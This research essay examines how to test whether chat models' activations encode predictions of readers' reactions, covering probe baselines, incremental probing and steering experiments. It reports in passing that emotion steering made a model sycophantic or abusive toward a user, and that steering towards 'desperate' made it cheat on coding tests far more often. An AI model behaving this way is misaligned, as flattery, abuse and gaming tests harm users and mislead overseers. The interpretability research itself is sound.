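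These people didn't write the prompts. If the context is the same for all 25, the model's activations are identical, and no probe can distinguish the people. Researchers would have to add something about each reader to the context. The dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) may be better suited to this. It records the choices of 3,603 people in five countries, who were told to follow their own opinions. They started with prompts written in advance, and the median participant completed 26 conversations. Where several people judged the same replies, researchers could add each person's choices from other conversations to the context.

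PRISM has detailed profiles of its participants, but it can't be used for these experiments because each conversation belongs to one participant, so no two people rated the same reply (*Whose Gold?*, 2026). The same study found that two groups of annotators could disagree substantially about individual items and still rank six models in the same order, so average scores can hide large differences between readers.

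| Data | Who judges | Replies per context | Judges per reply | Next message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | The person who asked | Up to 4 | 1 | Only after the preferred reply |
| ThoughtTrace | The person who asked | 1 | 1 | After every reply but the last |
| HH-RLHF | A person comparing two replies | 2 | 1 | None |
| *Artificial Hivemind* | Recruited raters | Several | 25 | None |

The text baseline has to receive the same description of the reader as the model does. Otherwise, the probe could outperform it just because the probe had more information. One suitable baseline is the judge in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, which receives the user's profile and a memory of earlier sessions along with the conversation and the reply. It first checks whether the reply meets this user's minimum standard, and then whether it qualifies for the highest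 score.

Keeping the reply constant doesn't rule out a probe that detects generous raters. Some people give high ratings to nearly everything, and a model might recognise them from how they write. An experiment has to vary both the reader and the reply to rule this out.

Researchers can test whether a probe detects a predicted reaction even when every writer has a different story and conversation. For each conversation, they prepare one reply that praises the story and one that criticises it, then choose at random which one the writer gets. They run both versions through the model and calculate the difference between the probe's readings. If the probe detects only the writer's mood or generosity, the difference is zero. If it detects only warmth, the difference is about the same for every writer. If the model predicts reactions, the difference should be large for writers whom criticism would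 hurt badly and small for those it would barely affect. Because the replies are assigned at random, researchers can check this against the writers' ratings. The ratings of the praised and criticised groups should be far apart among writers with a large predicted difference and close together among the rest.

A probe that passed would detect something specific to this reader and this reply. It might still be detecting a prediction of the reader's next message rather than the reader's state, because readers who are badly hurt also complain more often.

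### Readers who hide their reactions

Readers who reply politely or stay silent are useful test cases because their outward response doesn't reveal their reaction. The basic test is to find many people who wrote nearly the same thing, such as "thanks", and check whether the probe separates those who privately reported being hurt from those who were pleased. A probe that had found only the tone of the reader's next message would fail.

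Two readers can write the same message even if the model predicted different messages from them. For example, the model might give one reader a 30% chance of complaining and another a 2% chance, and both might write "thanks". A probe that detects the predicted chance of a complaint would separate these readers, even though it has found only a prediction of the message. Researchers therefore need to match readers on the model's forecast as well as on the actual message.

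ThoughtTrace is the best source of readers whose messages don't show their reactions. Its participants usually continued with the same task whatever their private reaction, so a plain follow-up question often hides dissatisfaction. The dataset also includes some silent readers, because participants could record a reaction to the last reply in a conversation. Silence is partly predictable, so the forecast has to include "writes nothing" as an option.

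Position in the conversation can confound these experiments. Plain approval made up 67% of reactions early in conversations and 79% late in them, so a probe that detects only how long the conversation has been going would predict approval better than chance.

Jin and colleagues also found that three leading models of the time predicted users' messages with an average similarity of 21.6 out of 100 from the conversation alone, and 30.6 with the users' private notes added. So people's thoughts influence what they write, and training a model to predict messages may reward it for estimating those thoughts. The notes covered people's reasons for sending messages as well as their reactions, so the reactions alone may help less.

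Suppose a probe still separates hurt readers from pleased ones when both groups send matching messages and the model's forecasts for them also match. Predicting the next message then cannot explain the result for these readers, but predicting other text could. A model that learned about hidden hurt from novels may apply the concept to any polite person who has just been criticised.

A probe can be tested on readers who react unusually to feedback. If a writer mentions early on that praise makes them suspicious and that they trust only harsh editors, the usual pattern from fiction, in which praise pleases people, gives the wrong prediction. A probe that predicts such writers' reactions correctly has found something that depends on what the particular person wrote. That result would still not show where the model learned to make the prediction, and probably no test on finished conversations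 could.

### The incremental test

The remaining approach is to give a predictor everything that could explain a probe's success and check whether the activations still help. Let ũ be a set of next messages sampled from the model at the end of the reply, and let h be the activations there. For any set of inputs X, let L(X) be the lowest average loss that a chosen type of predictor can reach:

L(X) = min over f of E[−log f(S₁ | X)]

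Here f(S₁ | X) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the state the reader actually reported. The quantity of interest is the fall in loss when the activations are added:

gain = L(c, r, ũ) − L(c, r, ũ, h)

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed this kind of comparison for language models in *Conditional probing*. Researchers had usually trained one probe on the activations and another on a baseline, then subtracted the scores, as in the formula given earlier for persuasion. Subtraction can mislead when the activations and the baseline contain different information. Suppose that some activations encode part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Since most words aren't ambiguous, a probe on these activations would do worse than a baseline that just looks up each word, and the difference would be negative. Comparing the baseline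 with a probe that gets both the baseline and the activations avoids this problem, because the activations only have to supply what the baseline lacks.

In RoBERTa, an older language model, subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. But Hewitt and colleagues found that only the information already available from the input layer fades, and the rest persists.

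As with the persuasion probe, a predictor with unlimited power would gain nothing from h or from the generated messages ũ, because the model produces both from c and r. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to an encrypted document, which has the same information as the original but is much less useful to anyone without the key. The gain from h therefore measures how much easier the activations make the prediction for a particular type of predictor, such as a linear one.

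The test also has to use people who are not in the training data, because a predictor may otherwise recognise them. Naous and colleagues avoided this problem when they trained UserLM-8b by keeping all of each user's conversations on the same side of the split.

### An example with two outcomes

In this invented example, a predictor estimates whether readers were pleased. The table uses AUROC because it is easier to interpret than loss. The last column gives the number of mistakes in 100 pairs, each with one pleased and one displeased reader.

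| Inputs | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context and reply | 0.74 | 26 |
| Also sampled next messages | 0.80 | 20 |
| Also activations (first outcome) | 0.81 | 19 |
| Also activations (second outcome) | 0.90 | 10 |

The rise from 0.74 to 0.80 shows that the model's own guesses about what readers would write help to predict how those readers felt, as one would expect from the deflationary argument.

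If adding the activations then raises the AUROC only from 0.80 to 0.81, nearly everything this predictor can extract from them is also in the text or the sampled messages. The 0.01 gain may be due to chance. With 250 pleased and 250 displeased readers, an AUROC near 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.02. Comparing two predictors on the same readers is more precise, but such a small gain would still be hard to establish.

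The first outcome means that ordinary prediction is enough to explain what the probe found. It doesn't show that the model has no estimate of S₁, because a model could estimate how the reader feels and use that estimate to predict the message. The sampled messages would then reveal most of the estimate, and the activations would add little.

If adding the activations raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90, it halves the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order. The probe would then have found information about readers' reactions that neither the text predictor nor the sampled messages provided. The model might be able to tell which polite readers are hurt, but it could also be forecasting messages after the next one. To check, researchers can sample several further turns of the conversation instead of one message. Before accepting the result, they also have to make sure that the 0.80 baseline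 wasn't too low.

### How the gain can be false

A weak text baseline can make a probe on activations look good. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) probes reasoning models for the tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer. One of its checks predicts this tendency from whether the word "user" appears, and is right only 50 to 56% of the time. This result only rules out an explanation based on that one word. Other words might predict a good deal, so it doesn't confirm the paper's claim that vocabulary alone doesn't explain the probe's success.

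In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) probed language models for whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. The probes did well, but so did simple classifiers that used only short sequences of words. For predicting readers' reactions, a fair baseline would be a strong language model fine-tuned on the same labels. Another check is to replace the chat model's activations with those of a different model of similar quality. If the gain is the same, it probably comes from a better general representation of the text.

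Poor samples cause the same problem less obviously. At temperature 0, Qwen3.5 models mostly repeat the user's prompt when writing the user's turn. Repeated prompts contain almost no information about the reader, so the AUROC would stay near 0.74. Adding the activations might then raise it a lot just because they contain the forecast that the samples failed to express.

Even perfect sampling can be too sparse. Suppose that the model gives one writer a 4% chance of complaining and another a 0.5% chance. The activations could encode these probabilities exactly, but the samples show them only through how often a complaint turns up:

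| Messages sampled | Chance of at least one complaint, first writer | Second writer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 34% | 5% |
| 100 | 98% | 39% |

If researchers sampled only one message per writer, the activations would seem to add a lot even if they contained only a forecast of the next message. Researchers can sample more messages, or give the predictor the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed list of possible messages, such as "thanks" and "that's not what I asked for".

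Researchers can also use a model that better predicts users' messages. On PRISM conversations, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 15 on users' messages, compared with 40 for the chat version of Llama 3 8B. If a gain disappears when UserLM-8b generates the messages, it was probably due to the chat model's poor samples. The later simulators by Naous and colleagues, which write a hidden evaluation before each message, would be a particularly demanding comparison. In a 12-billion-parameter model, adding the evaluation lowered perplexity on real messages slightly, from 3.3 to 3.1.

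### How a real prediction can be missed

The test can also fail to find a prediction that is there. Imagine that two numbers in the activations encode the reader's reaction as follows:

| First number | Second number | Reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | Pleased |
| −1 | −1 | Pleased |
| 1 | −1 | Hurt |
| −1 | 1 | Hurt |

The reader is pleased when the two numbers match. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of them, so if the four cases are equally common, its AUROC is 0.5, as it was for the raters with opposite tastes. A probe that multiplies the two numbers classifies all four cases correctly.

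Hewitt and colleagues argue that choosing a type of probe amounts to a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property. A null result with a linear probe is evidence against a linear code but doesn't rule out others. A more powerful probe could detect some of those, but its success is harder to interpret. For example, if the activations encode the reply's warmth and the reader's taste for warmth separately, the probe could multiply the two and produce a prediction that the model didn't compute. Reporting results from both a linear probe and a small nonlinear one at least shows how much the result depends on the choice of probe.

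A null result can also come from reading the wrong token or layer, or from noisy labels. Researchers can check for these problems by running the whole procedure on data with a known answer. Jerpelea did something similar by planting a hidden variable in ordinary-looking text, which made it possible to calculate how well an ideal observer could do. Researchers could likewise plant a hidden mood in simulated readers, letting it depend on the replies and only occasionally affect the messages. If the test missed the planted mood, its failure to find one in real readers would mean very little.

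### Before and after post-training

Many developers of open models release both the pretrained, or base, model and a version trained further to be an assistant. Running the same conversations through both can show when information about readers' reactions appeared. If a probe works as well on the base model as on the assistant model, assistant training can't have created the information. If it works only on the assistant model, pretraining alone can't explain the result.

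Similar comparisons suggest that much of the information will already be in the base model. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) probed for what the sender of a message wanted to achieve, and reports that a base model represents this too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared the training stages of Olmo, an open model family, on a direction for whether the model is being tested. The direction hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning (cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between later stages). Its similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near 0, so the base model already had much of this direction.

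Researchers should compare probe results as well as the models' answers. Laubrock studied six base models and their finished versions, and found that further training mainly changed how the models used information when answering. For AI-written texts, further training made the answers worse on average, even though probes could separate the texts well. For negated statements, probes could tell almost perfectly in every model whether a statement was true, but several base models answered poorly until further training fixed this. A base model may therefore have information about how a reader will react even if it can't say how.

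The base and finished models also differ in ways unrelated to readers. A base model may never have been trained on the chat template, so it is fairer to test both models on a plain transcript as well. The finished model could also score higher because it represents the quality of replies better, so the incremental test is more useful than the raw probe score at each stage.

Researchers could compare reaction prediction with next-message prediction more directly by using versions of the model saved during training. For each version, they could measure how much the activations help predict the reader's reaction, as well as the model's perplexity on real users' messages. If both kinds of prediction get worse together as developers train only on the assistant's words, the model was probably predicting the reaction as part of predicting the message. If the activations become more helpful while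 the model gets worse at predicting users' messages, that explanation becomes hard to defend.

Reinforcement learning would be the most interesting stage to examine. Researchers could train one copy of a model on people's ratings and another copy of the same model on unit tests, which involve no reader. A gain that grew only in the first copy would suggest that the model had learned something about the raters from their ratings.

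## Whether the prediction influences the reply

Even if a model's activations contain a genuine prediction of the reader's reaction, that prediction may play no part in how the model writes. A model could predict that the author of the short story will be disappointed and still write the same criticism it would have written without the prediction. Three claims need separating:

1. Decoding: a probe can read the predicted reaction from the activations.
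2. Influence: changing the representation of that reaction changes the reply.
3. Guidance: the reply changes so as to bring about the reaction or avoid it.

A good probe score is evidence only that a prediction of the reader's reaction can be decoded from the activations. To show that the prediction influences the reply, researchers must intervene on the activations and find that the reply changes, even if the change is pointless. To show that the prediction guides the reply, they must also find that the change suits the model's aim.

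Hanna and Ameisen separate influence from planning in a similar way, using the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" in between anyway, so it hasn't chosen its words to lead up to "Austin". Likewise, a representation of disappointment could make a reply sound sadder without affecting the choice between praise and criticism. (The edit from "reward" to "penalty" in Claude Opus 4.6 came close to showing guidance, but by a rule in the prompt.)

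### Decoding without influence

A clear example of decoding without influence concerns a model's own uncertainty. Asvin G. and Lindsey (May 2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied the entropy of the next-token prediction in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the probability of token v. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and rises as the probabilities spread out. The researchers grouped activations by entropy and averaged each group. The averages formed an orderly curve, so the activations encode the entropy of the model's next-token prediction.

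They then steered the model towards each of 20 such averages, which covered entropies from 0 to 0.93 nats. If the model relied on this representation, its actual entropy should have changed by about as much as the target did. Over the whole range, it changed by only 0.04 nats on chats and 0.06 nats on web text.

Steering did have an effect on a related representation, which tracks surprise, meaning how unlikely the latest token was according to the model's previous prediction. Steering towards higher surprise raised the entropy by roughly the expected amount, so steering can work on this kind of representation. The two experiments aren't perfectly matched, because they used different layers and steering strengths. Asvin G. and Lindsey write that many of their easily decoded representations are not causal, though they report a detailed negative result for only one.

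A prediction of disappointment could likewise be a by-product that helps predict the writer's next message but doesn't affect the reply.

Probes can also decode information at a token where the model doesn't use it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had models write the second line of rhyming couplets. Probes at the line break could predict the final word of the second line, on average eight tokens ahead, much better than they could predict ordinary text at that distance. Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63% of second lines to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it switched almost none, although the probes had worked on those models too. Those two models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, and replacing the activation at that word did change what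 they wrote.

The intervention result comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between the models is large. Probing alone would have suggested that all three models used the line break.

Steering shows that the prediction influences the reply only if the reply changes, not just the probe's reading. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations behind a probe for truthful and deceptive answers into features. Changing the features that only the probe relied on altered its reading but not the model's behaviour, while changing a smaller set shared by the probe and the model affected both. After steering, a probe's reading may therefore indicate that the reader will be disappointed even if the model's own prediction hasn't changed.

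### Steering towards disappointment

The most direct test of influence uses the short story. Researchers would first find a direction that separates writers who privately reported disappointment from those who were pleased, with the controls for mood and reply quality described earlier. They would then give the model a new story, add this direction to its activations just before the reply, and compare the steered reply with an unsteered one. They would also add a random direction of the same size to see how any disturbance of that size changes the reply. Since the story and request stay the same, only the steering can explain a systematic difference.

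The replies in this table are invented:

| Steered reply | What it suggests |
| --- | --- |
| "The ending is too abrupt." (unchanged) | The representation is idle |
| "Sadly, the ending is too abrupt, and it lets the whole story down." | Tone has leaked into the reply |
| "The opening is strong. The ending could use a little more room." | The prediction may be guiding the reply |

A model may use a prediction even if steering along a probe's direction leaves the reply unchanged. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested whether models use information about the understood subject of a verb (in "Ann promised Ben to leave", the person leaving is Ann). Steering along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength, but replacing whole activations with those from another sentence changed the answers. The model therefore used the information, but steering along the probe's direction was the wrong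 way to change it.

The direction could also be wrong because it was learned from other models' replies. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared how one chat model represents uncertainty on its own replies and on replies swapped in from another model. The two sets of directions were nearly orthogonal, even though the chat format was the same. If the same is true of predicted reactions, a direction learned from the PRISM replies, which older models wrote, might have no effect when a current model writes its own. Learning the direction from replies by the model under test would be safer.

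A representation that has no effect on the reply may still affect what the model writes afterward. Researchers can check this by steering the representation at the end of the reply and having the model write the user's next message. If steering turns that message into a complaint, the model uses the representation to predict user messages but not to write replies, as the deflationary argument would lead us to expect.

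Gloomier replies are a likely side effect. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their "sad" direction made the words "grief", "tears" and "lonely" more likely. A direction for disappointed readers could similarly favour sad words, regardless of whose sadness it represents. Steering for other traits can also change tone. In an example from *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026), Gemma was asked whether it would describe itself as very organised. It flatly denied having such traits when unsteered, but agreed enthusiastically when steered.

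### Why a gentler reply isn't enough

A gentler reply is the most interesting result, but it could come from a change in the model's estimate of the reader's present state. Sofroniew and colleagues produced a similar effect by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 with "other speaker" directions as it replied to a user who had written only "Hi, Claude." With the direction for an angry user, the model said it understood that the user was upset and apologised for the inconvenience. With the direction for a nervous user, it said "Don't worry, I'm here to help."

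These replies suit someone who is already upset, and the "other speaker" directions can't distinguish S₀ from S₁. Some of the other steered replies made little sense, such as a welcome to a luxury car dealership when the other speaker was supposed to be surprised. To check whether a direction for disappointment also fails to distinguish S₀ from S₁, researchers could ask the steered model how the writer feels now, before reading any feedback. If the direction does distinguish them, steering shouldn't change the answer.

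Steering could also change the model's opinion of the story. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that steering models against their own opinions on subjects such as policy, morals and choices of technology shifted the advice they gave, while steering along control directions did not. If steering towards disappointment raised the model's opinion of the story, the reply would become kinder for a reason unrelated to the reader's feelings. To test for this, researchers could ask the steered model to grade the story for an editor, in a report the writer will never see. If the grade stays the same but the feedback to the writer becomes gentler, a changed opinion is an unlikely explanation.

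A reply that passes both checks could still come from a model that imitates tactful people. Its training data contain many examples of teachers, editors and friends softening their words when someone is likely to be hurt, so the model could learn to associate expected disappointment with gentle wording. The prediction would then influence the reply only through this association, without the model having to compare how different replies would affect the writer.

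### Changing the model's aim

A model that uses its prediction to pursue an aim should respond differently when the aim changes. One simple way to describe such a model is to give each possible reply r a value:

value(r) = m(r) + w · P(pleased | c, r)

Here m(r) covers everything else that matters, such as accuracy, and w is the weight on pleasing the reader. w is positive if the aim is to comfort the reader, negative if the aim is to provoke them, and 0 if their feelings are irrelevant. A model needn't calculate anything like this explicitly.

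With the earlier numbers, the predicted chance that the writer will be pleased is 0.9 after praise and 0.2 after criticism, so the prediction adds 0.7w to the case for praise. If steering lowers the chance after criticism to 0.05, the prediction adds 0.85w. This strengthens the case for praise if the model aims to comfort and weakens it if the model aims to provoke.

The formula also reveals a problem with steering towards disappointment in general. If steering lowers both chances by 0.1, the difference is still 0.7, and the choice between praise and criticism stays the same even in a model that relies on its predictions. The direction therefore has to represent how badly this writer would take criticism compared with praise. For a direction of that kind, the explanations make different predictions:

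| What explains the effect | Aim: comfort the reader | Aim: provoke the reader | Aim: judge only the story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idle representation | No change | No change | No change |
| Leaked tone | Gloomier | Gloomier | Gloomier |
| Habit of tact | Gentler | Gentler | Gentler |
| Prediction serves the aim | Gentler | Harsher | No change |

The researchers would state the aim in the system prompt. Before steering the model, they would have to check that its replies follow this aim, because a model trained to be kind may be gentle even when told to provoke the reader.

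If the reply becomes harsher when the model is told to provoke, a single habit of tact can't explain its behavior. The model could still be imitating what it has read, since novels contain cruel characters who attack people's weak points. Including writers who distrust praise makes the test harder to pass by habit, because comforting them means being blunt. A model that adjusted correctly to many unfamiliar combinations of aim and reader would have to work out what would affect each person. Imitating someone who plans around reactions would then differ little in practice from planning around them.

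No published experiment appears to have steered a chat model's prediction of a reader's reaction in this way.

### Emotion steering, flattery and harshness

The closest published result on flattery is from Sofroniew and colleagues, who steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion directions derived from short stories. They used conversations that encouraged giving in to the user, and scored the model's replies for sycophancy and harshness (unnecessary criticism or negativity).

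Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the replies more sycophantic. Steering away from these emotions reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher. Steering towards "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made them harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

In one conversation, a user believes that their paintings predict the future and is now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test. When the researchers steered it towards "loving", at a strength of a tenth of the activations' usual size, it called the paintings "a profound gift" and suggested painting hopeful scenes. When they steered it away from "loving" by the same amount, it rejected the belief more bluntly. Steering it away from "calm" made it swear at the user and demand that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

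This is good evidence of influence, but the emotion is the assistant's, not the reader's. The story-based directions mostly match the directions for the current speaker's emotions, and during the reply the speaker is the assistant. A more loving assistant may flatter the painter because flattery fits its warm manner, without predicting that the painter will be pleased. Sofroniew and colleagues steered with the "other speaker" directions only on the greeting, so their effect on sycophancy is unknown.

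The same study shows that an emotion can change what a model does without appearing in its words. In coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% when steered strongly towards it. In one example where steering towards "desperate" led the model to cheat, the transcript contained no clear sign of desperation.

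This complicates the short-story test. The steered reply could become gentler because the steering made the assistant more loving, even if its wording stayed neutral. Researchers should measure the assistant's own emotion directions while they steer, and remove any overlap between those directions and the one for the reader's disappointment.

### Draft, predict, revise

There is at least one system in which a prediction of the user's response guides the reply by design. *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, from October 2026, trained an assistant based on Qwen3-8B to work with a simulated user, played by the larger Qwen3-32B. In each round, the assistant can ask a question, write a draft or submit its last shown draft. When it writes a draft, it goes through a hidden loop:

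1. It writes what the user would most likely say in response to the draft.
2. A fixed set of word rules labels this predicted message "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". Question marks and words such as "wrong" or "instead" count as unsatisfied.
3. If the label is "unsatisfied", the assistant revises the draft and predicts again, up to a limit of three revisions. Otherwise, the user sees the draft.

The rules use only the predicted message, not the draft, so replacing "This is wrong" with "Looks good" would send the draft to the user unrevised. When the assistant revises, it sees its earlier drafts and predictions but gets no separate instructions on what to fix.

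Training combines reinforcement learning with a loss for predicting the user's messages. The reinforcement learning rewards success at the task and slightly penalises effort by the user. The researchers capped the prediction loss's contribution to each update at half that of reinforcement learning, to keep it from dominating.

| System | Maths problems solved (%) | Code tests passed (%) | Writing score |
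| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Draft-and-revise loop, no prediction loss | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Full system | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

The writing score, out of 100, measures word overlap with a reference document. The last two rows are the best comparison, because those systems have the same loop and reward. The differences are modest compared with the uncertainty (the standard errors for code are about 3 points each), but the prediction loss helped in all three domains, with or without the penalty for user effort. On maths, revisions improved the drafts more when the model had trained on predictions. With the prediction loss, users also had to send 8% fewer messages on coding tasks and 17% fewer on writing tasks.

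Training with the prediction loss raised the predictions' word overlap with the user's actual messages from 14.0 to 43.8 on coding and from 10.5 to 35.8 on writing. Without that loss, the final figures were 12.8 and 15.8. Reward alone taught the model little about what the user would write, even though the model had a built-in way to use its predictions. This gives some reason to doubt that reinforcement learning would teach a model to anticipate reactions simply because doing so raises its reward, but a larger model or longer training might give a different result.

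### A known case for testing probes

This system would be useful for checking the methods, because the prediction exists and affects the reply. Researchers could train a probe on the activations at the end of a draft, before the assistant starts writing its prediction, to tell whether the predicted message will be satisfied or unsatisfied. They could then steer along the probe's direction. If the method works, steering towards "unsatisfied" should make the predicted message more critical and lead to more revisions. If the probe predicts the label well but steering has no effect even in this system, a similar failure in an ordinary chat model would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use its predictions.

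The main limitation is that the assistant writes its prediction as text. As with a reasoning model's written thoughts, a probe on later activations could succeed just because they encode those words. Revising after such a prediction is also much like revising after real feedback. Before the assistant starts writing the prediction, the activations may contain little of it, because the model can work it out word by word as it writes. A probe at the end of the draft could therefore fail even though the prediction guides the final reply.

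The system also predicts the next message U rather than the reader's state S₁, and its word rules count even an empty message as satisfaction. It therefore guides replies using a predicted message alone and doesn't need to predict how the reader feels.

Researchers could get closer to an ordinary chat model by training the system as before and then having it reply without writing any predictions. If its replies kept some of the improvement, researchers could test whether the activations now contain the prediction that used to appear as text, and whether changing that prediction still changes the reply.
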